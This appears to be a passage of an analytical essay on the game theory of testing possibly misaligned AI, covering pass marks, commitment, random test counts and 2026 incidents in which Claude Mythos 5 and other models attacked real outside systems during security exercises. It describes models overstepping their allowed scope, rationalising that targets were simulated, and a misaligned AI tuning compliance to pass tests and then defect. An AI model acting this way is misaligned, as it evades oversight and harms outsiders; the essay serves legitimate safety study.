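Let π be the tester's probability, before any test, that the AI is misaligned. There is one real task, and the tester gains G if the AI complies in it, loses 1 if it defects, and gets 0 if she doesn't deploy. An aligned AI always complies. A misaligned AI again gets R from defecting in deployment and −1 from complying, so u = −1/R.

Suppose she knew that the AI was misaligned and that it complied with probability q. Deploying it would earn her qG − (1 − q) on average, which is positive if q is above 1/(G + 1). The AI would earn (1 − q)R − q on average, which is positive if q is below R/(R + 1). Both averages can be positive for the same q only if R/(R + 1) is greater than 1/(G + 1), which simplifies to R > 1/G.

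If R is no greater than 1/G, the tester can never profit from a misaligned AI. She should aim for screening, which earns her at most (1 − π)G. If R is greater than 1/G, she can profit from a misaligned AI that complies often enough, so she should aim for disciplining. The most she can then earn is

(1 − π)G + π(RG − 1)/(R + 1).

Whether disciplining is worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes of the task. If one defection does a thousand times as much harm as compliance does good, G is 0.001, and disciplining is worthwhile only if the AI values defecting more than a thousand times as much as it dislikes complying.

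In a milder case, G and R are both 2 and π is one half. The tester needs a misaligned AI to comply at least a third of the time, and the AI is willing to comply up to two thirds of the time. If she deploys without testing, a misaligned AI always defects, and her average payoff is 0.5. Perfect screening would raise it to 1, and disciplining could raise it to at most 1.5.

### A binding rule and a lower pass mark

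Chen and colleagues prove that a tester who can commit to a rule gets as close as she likes to the better of these payoffs if she can run enough tests. When screening is better, she runs as many tests as she can and refuses the AI after a single defection. That rule is too strict when disciplining is better, as the example shows.

| Rule | Misaligned AI complies | Misaligned AI passes | Tester's expected payoff |
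|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy without testing | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Pass 1 test out of 1 | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Pass 2 out of 2 | 44% | 20% | 1.03 |
| Pass 10 out of 10 | 61% | 0.7% | 1.003 |
| Pass 55 out of 100 | 57% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Pass 600 out of 1,000 | 61% | 84% | 1.35 |
| Limit with ever more tests | 67% | 100% | 1.50 |

With ten strict tests, a misaligned AI complies often enough to be well worth deploying, but it almost never passes. A pass mark below 100% lets the tester keep the good behaviour and also deploy the AI. Over many tests, the share in which the AI complies will be close to q, so it will nearly always pass if q is slightly above the pass mark and nearly always fail if q is slightly below. The AI therefore does best to keep q just above the mark, as long as this is still below R/(R + 1). With only 100 tests, luck affects the result more, so the tester has to set the mark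 further below that limit.

The tester is deliberately deploying systems that she has seen defect dozens of times. This makes sense only because G is 2. A lenient mark would be a bad choice for the coding assistant, where security holes are the whole concern.

### If the tester can reconsider

When screening is best, the tester doesn't need to commit to the strict rule, because she already wants to follow it. An AI that has failed a test is certainly misaligned and defects too often to be worth deploying, while one that has passed every test may well be aligned if there were enough of them. Suppose G is 0.5, R is 1 and she starts 90% confident that the AI is misaligned. If she deployed it after one clean test, she would lose on average; after two she would break even, and after three she would gain.

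When disciplining is best, the strict rule can undermine itself. Suppose G and R are both 2 and there are two tests. A misaligned AI that expected the tester to follow the rule would comply 44% of the time. Because of that compliance, a tester free to reconsider would deploy the AI even after it failed, so the AI would have no reason to comply.

In equilibrium, therefore, the tester must be indifferent between deploying and not deploying an AI she knows to be misaligned. This requires the AI to comply with probability 1/(G + 1), or one third in the example. She can achieve this with a single strict test, because the AI's best reply is to comply a third of the time. The misaligned AI then earns her nothing on average, whether she deploys it or not, and her overall payoff is 1. Chen and colleagues prove that she can never get more than (1 − π)G in equilibrium. Commitment could raise her payoff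 by up to 0.5 in this example.

Usually no whole number of strict tests makes the AI comply at exactly the rate that leaves the tester indifferent. If R were 3 instead of 2, one strict test would make the AI comply 37.5% of the time, which is too often. Chen and colleagues have the tester deploy some AIs that failed only the last test. Here she would deploy one failing AI in thirteen, which lowers the AI's compliance to a third. She is indifferent at that rate, so she loses nothing by deploying them.

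If the AI would rather comply than stay undeployed (u above 0), Chen and colleagues find that the tester can get full compliance with or without commitment. The equilibrium without commitment looks fragile because every AI always complies in it. If one did fail a test, the tester would still expect it to comply in deployment, so she would have no reason to carry out the threat that makes it comply.

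### Equilibrium for players who forget

"Equilibrium" needs a special meaning here because the usual kind may not exist. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has one if players can use mixed strategies, but a game may have none if a forgetful player has to randomize anew at each decision.

Lambert and colleagues give an example in which no pair of strategies is stable. They add a policeman to the absent-minded driver problem. He can wait at the first exit or on the motorway beyond the second, and a camera catches the driver if she leaves at the second. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if not. If she continues with probability c at each exit and he waits at the first exit with probability w, she escapes with probability c²w + (1 − c)(1 − w). This is convex in c, so either always leaving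 at the first exit or always continuing is better for her than any random policy. But if she follows one of these fixed policies, the policeman will wait where she is going, and she then wants to switch to the other.

Their remedy is the *multiselves equilibrium*, in which each player controls only the present choice and cannot gain by changing it while all other choices stay fixed. Every finite game has such an equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues use it for their results without commitment.

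In the multiselves equilibrium of the policeman's game, the driver continues 62% of the time and the policeman waits at the first exit 45% of the time, so the driver escapes 38% of the time. Her policy is the worst possible one against that policeman. Always leaving at the first exit would let her escape 55% of the time. A multiselves equilibrium can therefore be a poor guide to what a player who can plan would do. The example with G and R equal to 2 does not have this problem, because complying a third of the time is also the AI's best plan against one strict test.

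### A random number of tests

A tester who cannot erase the AI's memory can still keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. The AI knows how many episodes it has been through, but not whether the current one is a test or deployment.

For screening, Chen and colleagues have the tester pick the number of tests at random, with each number from 0 to some maximum equally likely, and deploy the AI only if it passes them all. A misaligned AI does best to defect at once, since waiting risks having to comply in the real task and doesn't make the next episode any more likely to be real. If the maximum is 99, the tester deploys a misaligned AI only 1% of the time, when she draws zero tests.

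To discipline the AI, the tester makes later episodes more likely to be the real one. Suppose R is 2 and the AI puts off defecting by one episode. If the present episode is real, the AI loses 3, because it gets −1 instead of 2. If the next one is real, it gains 2. Waiting is therefore better if the next episode is more than 1.5 times as likely to be real as the present one. If the tester keeps this ratio just above 1.5, the AI complies in every episode until the last possible one and then defects.

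This deters defection with few tests. With at most nine, a misaligned AI defects in the real task about 34% of the time, and the tester earns 1.49. She earned only 1.35 when she tested a forgetful AI a thousand times with a pass mark of 600. The scheme assumes a single real task, because an AI that remembers would know it was deployed once it had counted more episodes than there could be tests.

If the AI gets something from complying, a simpler scheme works. Suppose each episode has the same chance p of being the real one, however many have gone before. Always complying is worth u to the AI and defecting now is worth p, so it always complies if p is below u. For u = 0.1, a 5% chance per episode would be low enough.

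All this depends on the tester's commitment. If there is a maximum number of tests, a misaligned AI that has been through that many knows it is deployed and defects for certain. A tester who reaches that point with a clean record has learned nothing, because a misaligned AI would have complied so far too. If she was too pessimistic to deploy without testing, she still will not deploy. The AI foresees this, so the last episode that could be real comes earlier, and the same argument applies there. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment she can do no better than decide on her initial belief alone. In the example she earns 0.5, and if π were 80% she would never deploy and would earn 0. They show that the argument extends to schemes with no maximum, because a misaligned AI that dislikes complying always has a best reply that defects for certain at some point.

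The two methods also require different commitments from the tester. To discipline a forgetful AI, she must refuse to deploy a system that she would profit from deploying. If she uses a random number of tests, she must sometimes deploy a system that will certainly defect if it is misaligned. Chen and colleagues regard the first commitment as far weaker, but it is the one that commercial pressure works against.

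### Paying to simulate another player

In Chen and colleagues' model, tests cost nothing. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a player who can pay to learn exactly what another will do. In its example, Alice has $100,000 and can entrust it to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her $100,000. She can walk away, trust the AI, or pay $7,000 to simulate it before deciding. The AI cannot react to being simulated.

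Without simulation, Alice walks away and nobody gains. With simulation, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble supplies a defecting AI 7% of the time, while Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. If Bobble never defected, Alice would stop simulating to save money, and Bobble would then be tempted to defect. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000 in this equilibrium. If Alice could commit to simulating every time, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would gain $18,000.

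Cheaper simulation makes Bobble's AI defect less often, but it does not make Alice check more often. If simulation cost $1,000, the AI would defect only 1% of the time. Alice would still check five times in six, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs do not depend on what she pays for checking.

Simulation helps both players in games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In a zero-sum game, it helps only the simulator. It can harm both players when their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private.

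The benefits are less secure if the AI can randomise in a way nobody can predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) let Alice learn only how often the AI cooperates when she simulates it. Trusting the AI now gains her $20,000 if it cooperates and loses her $100,000 if it doesn't, and simulation costs $2,000. Once she has paid, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than about 83% of the time, because the fee is gone either way, but she needs a rate of 85% to recover the fee. The AI's owner has no reason to offer more than the lower rate, so Alice would lose money by simulating. She therefore doesn't simulate, and walks away as before.

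Partial trust can make the arrangement work again. Suppose Alice can risk less of her money, so that she stands to gain $10,000 or lose $25,000, and the AI cannot tell which option she has chosen. She now trusts it fully only if it cooperates at least 88% of the time. At that rate, full trust earns her about $5,900, which more than covers the fee. A developer who can limit a release is in a similar position, provided that the AI cannot detect the limits.

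A binding pass mark would also work. If Alice could commit to rejecting any AI that cooperated less than 95% of the time, the owner would gain by supplying one that met the mark, and she would keep $12,000 after paying the fee. Disciplining requires the same commitment, since she must be willing to turn down an AI that cooperates 90% of the time and would still be profitable for her.

### Auditing a player against a known strategy

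A tester who commits to a pass mark also has to decide how to treat honest mistakes. Work on auditing addresses a similar problem, in which the auditor knows how an honest player would behave. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who meet repeatedly and have agreed to randomise in a certain way. A single action rarely proves that someone has broken the agreement, so each player runs a statistical test on the others and starts punishing when it rejects the hypothesis that they are keeping the agreement. The paper identifies two possible errors, punishing an honest player and missing a dishonest one. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concerns detecting such deviations while play continues.

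In the coding assistant example, forgiving accidental failures can let a misaligned assistant leave many more holes. The aligned assistant that accidentally leaves a hole in 0.1% of its tasks has only a 37% chance of a clean record. If the company forgives up to three failures in 1,000 tests, this assistant passes 98% of the time. But a misaligned assistant with u = 0 would then do best to leave holes in about 0.3% of tasks. It would pass 66% of the time and average 19 holes over 10,000 real tasks, counting 0 holes whenever it doesn't pass. It could average at most 3.7 when the company forgave no failures.

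Korakitis and Tzamos begin *Strategic Testing in Games* with chess champion Magnus Carlsen's 2022 accusation that Hans Niemann cheated. Their auditor first sets how often she is willing to accuse an honest player, then chooses which results to accept so that the winnings she lets through stay close to what an honest player would expect. They show that comparing only how often each action occurs can miss deviations that matter and exaggerate ones that don't. A tester who counts failures has the same problem, because a misaligned AI can save its few defections for the tasks where they are worth most.

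### Whether a developer would keep to its rule

The closest real counterpart to a binding deployment rule is an AI company's safety framework, which sets out when the company will hold a model back. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, it released a rewritten policy, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped the pledge to pause. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote of no longer "tying" the company "to the mast". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition"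 and a lack of effective regulation.

Other companies have been under the same pressure. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. These protocols are broader than a rule about passing tests, but the reason Anthropic gave is what the theory would predict. The disadvantages of holding back had grown, and nothing outside the company compelled it to keep its word.

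Companies do still hold models back. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes one case. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could keep pace. These decisions were presumably costly, and they count against the view that competition always leads companies to release. But they do not show that a developer can commit in the way disciplining requires. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release will hold it back without any prior commitment. The commitment matters when a model fails and the developer still expects to gain by releasing it.

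To model commercial pressure, suppose the developer loses k whenever it does not deploy. Without commitment, it will now deploy an AI it knows to be misaligned unless the expected loss from doing so is greater than k. This pressure leads the developer to deploy more AIs that fail its test, and it also lowers a misaligned AI's equilibrium rate of compliance from 1/(G + 1) to (1 − k)/(G + 1). With G and R equal to 2 and k = 0.5, the developer deploys a quarter of the AIs that fail its single test, and a misaligned AI complies a sixth of the time instead of a third.

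This happens only if the AI expects the developer to give way. A model trained on recent news might well expect that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers regarded the policy change as a broken commitment, and that some concluded that no such promise from a lab was worth anything. In the example, an AI that puts the chance of deployment after a failed test at 40% or more does best to defect every time. If the developer holds firm after all, the AI gives itself away in the test, so the developer benefits from perfect screening but not from discipline.

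A law could bind the developer more firmly than its own promise. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But such a law would still have to be enforced. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. The disciplining rule would also need a much stronger duty than publishing an assessment, because the developer would have to refuse deployment after a failed test.

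## Which way of choosing a trained model has

A developer who sets a testing rule has to guess how the AI will respond to it. The calculations so far assume that the AI either follows its best plan or uses some combination of decision theory and credence rule to reason afresh in each episode. A trained model might do neither. Training changes its internal settings in many small steps, each meant to make its behaviour score slightly better, rather than giving it a plan to follow. How the model chooses therefore depends on where those steps lead.

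### Where small improvements stop

Suppose an AI's policy changes in small steps, each raising its expected payoff at the planning stage. The process stops at a *stationary point*, where slight changes in the policy's probabilities no longer raise the payoff, to a first approximation. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) prove that the stationary points are exactly the policies that are stable under CDT with thirding.

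For example, the driver who controls only his present choice prefers to continue at an exit exactly when continuing slightly more often would raise the value of his plan. A process that adjusts a plan in small steps can therefore settle on one that such an agent would not want to change, even if nothing in the system has any belief about which episode it is in.

Small improvements can stop at a plan that is not the best. On Aumann, Hart and Perry's road with three exits, a driver who continues with probability c earns 7 − 7c + 22c² − 20c³ on average. This average falls until c reaches 7/30, rises until c reaches 1/2, and then falls again. From any starting point above 7/30, small improvements lead to 1/2, where the driver earns 6.5, and never to the best plan, which is to leave at the first exit and earn 7. If all starting points are equally likely, the driver ends up with the worse plan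 77% of the time.

Small steps can also stall when a better policy is close by. In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent can earn 5 only by choosing Left once and Right once in the same information set. An agent that always chooses a third action, Centre, earns nothing, and would still earn nothing if it changed a single choice. If it moves 0.5% of its choices to Left and 0.5% to Right, it gains 5 × 0.005², or about 0.0001. The slope at the starting point is exactly zero, although an even mix of Left and Right would earn 1.25.

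The best plan is easier to learn in the basic testing model, where the only other stationary point is always defecting. An AI that sometimes complies can therefore reach the best plan from any starting point by following the gradient. But the gradient may be too small to follow. If the coding assistant started out complying half the time, it would pass its 1,000 tests about once in 10^301 runs. A trial-and-error learner would never reach deployment, so it would never find out that complying more often leads to better results.

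### How hard it is to do better

An AI clever enough to look beyond small steps would face a different obstacle. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan under imperfect recall is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. It stays NP-hard even with only one information set and at most three moves on any path. No efficient general method can get arbitrarily close to the best plan either, unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

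Finding a stable policy is easier than finding the best one. Following the gradient leads to a roughly stable policy in a reasonable time, and only very high precision is thought to be out of reach. Deciding whether any stable policy is worth at least a given amount is also NP-hard.

These results concern the worst cases. In a 2026 study, Tewolde and colleagues compared solution methods on 61 specific problems. Some problems involve testing an AI in simulation, others involve a search in which privacy rules make the searcher forget every unsuitable candidate, and the rest are random decision trees. The study compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, with several methods that use only the gradient. It ran each gradient method from 12 random starting points and reported the median.

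| Method | Finished within the limits | Matched the best value that any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (exact) | 28% | 36% |
| Plain gradient method | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad (adapts its step size) | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching+ | 90% | 70% |

Regret matching+ comes from programs that play poker. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy, resets the total to zero if it turns negative, and chooses actions in proportion to the totals.

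On the eight testing problems the study tabulates individually, all the gradient-based methods reached the same value. On one with about 540,000 nodes, regret matching found a policy with a value of 8.54 in 19 seconds, while Gurobi had reached only 6.41 by its four-hour limit. The gradient-based methods did less well on the random trees. On one of these, Gurobi found a policy with a value of 0.69 without finishing its run, while regret matching stopped at 0.65 and the plain gradient method at 0.55.

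The agreement on testing problems does not prove that the methods found the best policies, since they could all have stopped at the same inferior one. Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem in which both kinds of method end up arbitrarily far below the best policy. Still, the agreement fits what the formula shows about simple tests, which is that they have a single local maximum. For an AI facing tests like these, getting stuck at an inferior policy is probably a smaller worry than never finding a direction of improvement.

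### Learners that cannot remember

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often produces policies that respond only to the present situation. Tewolde and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of imperfect recall. In 1994, Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed that such a learner may need to act at random when two situations look the same to it, and that the best random policy can outperform the best deterministic one by any margin.

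For example, suppose a learner moves between two rooms that look identical. In the first room, action A gives a reward of 1 and takes the learner to the second. In the second room, action B gives a reward of 1 and takes it back. The wrong action in either room gives a reward of -1 and leaves the learner where it is. A learner that always chooses A gets 1 at most once and then gets -1 at every step, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin averages 0 per step.

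If the learner tries different mixtures and keeps the ones that earn more reward, it will gradually move towards using the coin, even without knowing that the rooms look alike or that there are two of them. In the same way, a trained system could in principle come to defect at the rate given by the best plan without working out anything about tests.

### What training rewards

That would require the payoffs in the theory to affect training, and usually they don't. In the basic model, the AI cares only about what happens in deployment, while training rewards what happens in training. Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 1 whenever the system complies and 0 whenever it defects. The average reward per episode is then q, the probability that the system complies, and small training steps push q towards 1. The number of tests, the length of the deployment and the value of defecting there don't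 change this, because none of them affects the reward.

Imperfect rewards do not change this much. If the trainer's grading misses certain violations, training will favour them, and the system may keep committing them in deployment. But it would commit them whether or not it was being tested, so its behaviour would not depend on the risk of failing a test.

The theory therefore applies only if the system has goals about what happens in deployment and acts on them. It might acquire such goals as a by-product of training, for instance if it learned to value some outcome for its own sake wherever it occurs. A developer could also use results from deployment to train the next version. Those results would then shape that version's policy, but through rewards the developer sets, and the developer would presumably penalize any defection it noticed.

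A model with goals about deployment could work out the best plan, or at least reason towards a stable policy. Whether it kept to the plan would depend partly on its decision theory.

### What models answer about Newcomb's problem

Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, gave written questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers. Some questions had an undisputed answer and tested whether the model could follow the reasoning. CDT and EDT give different answers to others, so the model's responses showed which theory it leaned towards.

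The models differed considerably in which theory they favoured, but each tended to favour the same theory across different types of question. Models that did better on the questions with undisputed answers leaned more towards EDT. If that trend has continued, today's models should tend to treat their own choice as evidence about what other copies do. This is an extrapolation, because the models in the study are now at least two generations old.

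An AI that leans towards EDT would keep to its plan if it uses halving, but with thirding it would defect more often than planned in the basic model whenever the best plan is to randomise. It must also be able to carry out a random policy, and language models asked to act at a stated rate can act at a noticeably different one.

Two investigations in 2026 found that what a model says when asked can be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a long task, so its answers about hypothetical cases may not show how it would act.

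### When a model could not be sure that its target was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Each model had to judge from what it could observe whether the systems it could reach were part of the exercise.

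The model faces the same uncertainty here as at the action stage, but with different stakes. Suppose a model values solving the exercise at 1 and harming a real outsider at −h, and assigns probability p to the target being real. Even if attacking were certain to solve the exercise, the model should attack only if p × h is less than 1. A model that hedged this way would hold back as the evidence that the target is real grew stronger, while a model with a fixed policy would ignore that evidence.

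Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In a later replay, it once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. That estimate would justify going on only if real harm mattered to it less than 20 times as much as solving the exercise. When the investigators asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 2% or less. In 56% of the cases where they challenged it after it had admitted some possibility of harm, it went back to saying that the setting was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down what it was doing in 7%.

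The investigators also edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there. When they added signs that the outside systems were real, just before the model committed to its most harmful course, the share of replays in which its reasoning acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, before it had done any harm, the model went outside the limits of the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, with no significant difference whether the investigators added signs of reality, signs of simulation or neither.

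Only an unmistakable statement changed the model's behavior. When the researchers inserted a line saying that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original approach, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The model was able to recognise the evidence. When Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run, one at a time and without context, the instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described about 1% of them that way.

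The model's stated view also changed during the run. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of its replies to the investigators' questions. This fell to around 15% a few hundred actions later, and eventually to almost nothing. It then jumped to about 40% when the software replaced the model's detailed record of its work with a summary, as such software does when the record grows too long. Evidence that the situation was real had mounted during the decline, so a credence that followed the evidence would have risen for most of the run.

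The other two models that Anthropic examined closely behaved differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a copy of the internet. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

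### A replay in which the target was real

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concerns a separate case in July, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer unconnected to the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

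Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulated environment. They stopped the run just before a decisive step and had the model summarise its work so far. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model continue from each edited summary or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

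With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm; only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

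Both investigations suggest that the model reasoned toward conclusions that helped it do its task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that appeared in models' answers about the maintainer. One was that a file of instructions for AI assistants showed the maintainer to be an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they tested, including less capable ones, so lack of ability does not explain why it used them.

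The replay seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unmistakable statement stopped the model. Where the statement appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model saw, while the institute put its additions in a summary that also contained material suggesting the opposite. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The two incidents also differed in other ways, and neither investigation tested this explanation directly.

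### Hedging, a fixed policy or neither

Mythos 5's statements about whether the target was real changed a lot in response to evidence, but its actions hardly changed, so it was not hedging. If the rate of about 45% in Anthropic's replays were a deliberate mixture, chosen to balance gain against risk, it should have shifted when the risk appeared to grow.

A fixed policy would explain the model's insensitivity to ambiguous evidence, but not the rest of its behaviour. The same model usually stopped when it had just read a reminder, and often carried on when the reminder was a few turns old. Being told not to attack also affected it far more than being told that the target was real. This looks like persistence in a task, which a clear and recent instruction can interrupt, rather than a plan chosen beforehand or a fresh judgement about whether the model is in testing or deployment. Anthropic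 calls this persistence a "momentum effect".

The behaviour is also the reverse of what a strategic AI with harmful goals about deployment would do, which is to comply when it thinks it is in a test and defect when it thinks it is not. Mythos 5 behaved badly while stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, or of attempts to evade oversight, in any of the four incidents, so the theory's main condition appears not to hold in them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, on indirect evidence only, that training favours completing the task. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in its training runs, though such reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

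Newer models are harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to attack an outsider.

| Model | Tried to carry out an attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0 |

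The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at noticing when they are being tested. A model that behaved well only when it noticed a test would be using the Volkswagen strategy, and these exercises would not reveal it.

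Some of the low scores are not evidence of restraint. The reasons Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave for not completing an attack were mostly practical obstacles, while the other models' reasons were mostly that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's score of zero might therefore rise if attacking were easier.

GPT-6 Astra had a different suspicion. In 89% of its runs, it stated that its tools' replies were fabricated, and it still attacked in 32%. A model can suspect a test in two ways, with opposite effects on its conduct. If it thinks its environment is simulated, it may conclude that nobody can get hurt and feel free to act. If it thinks someone is judging its conduct, it has a reason to hold back. In Anthropic's own simulated version of its most serious incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.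 Because they were right, it is hard to predict what they would do in a real environment.

None of this rules out a model that follows the best plan. Souly and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research by four leading models and found no confirmed case. But if an AI defected in one task in 1,001, like the coding assistant, an investigator would have to observe about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it defect at least once.
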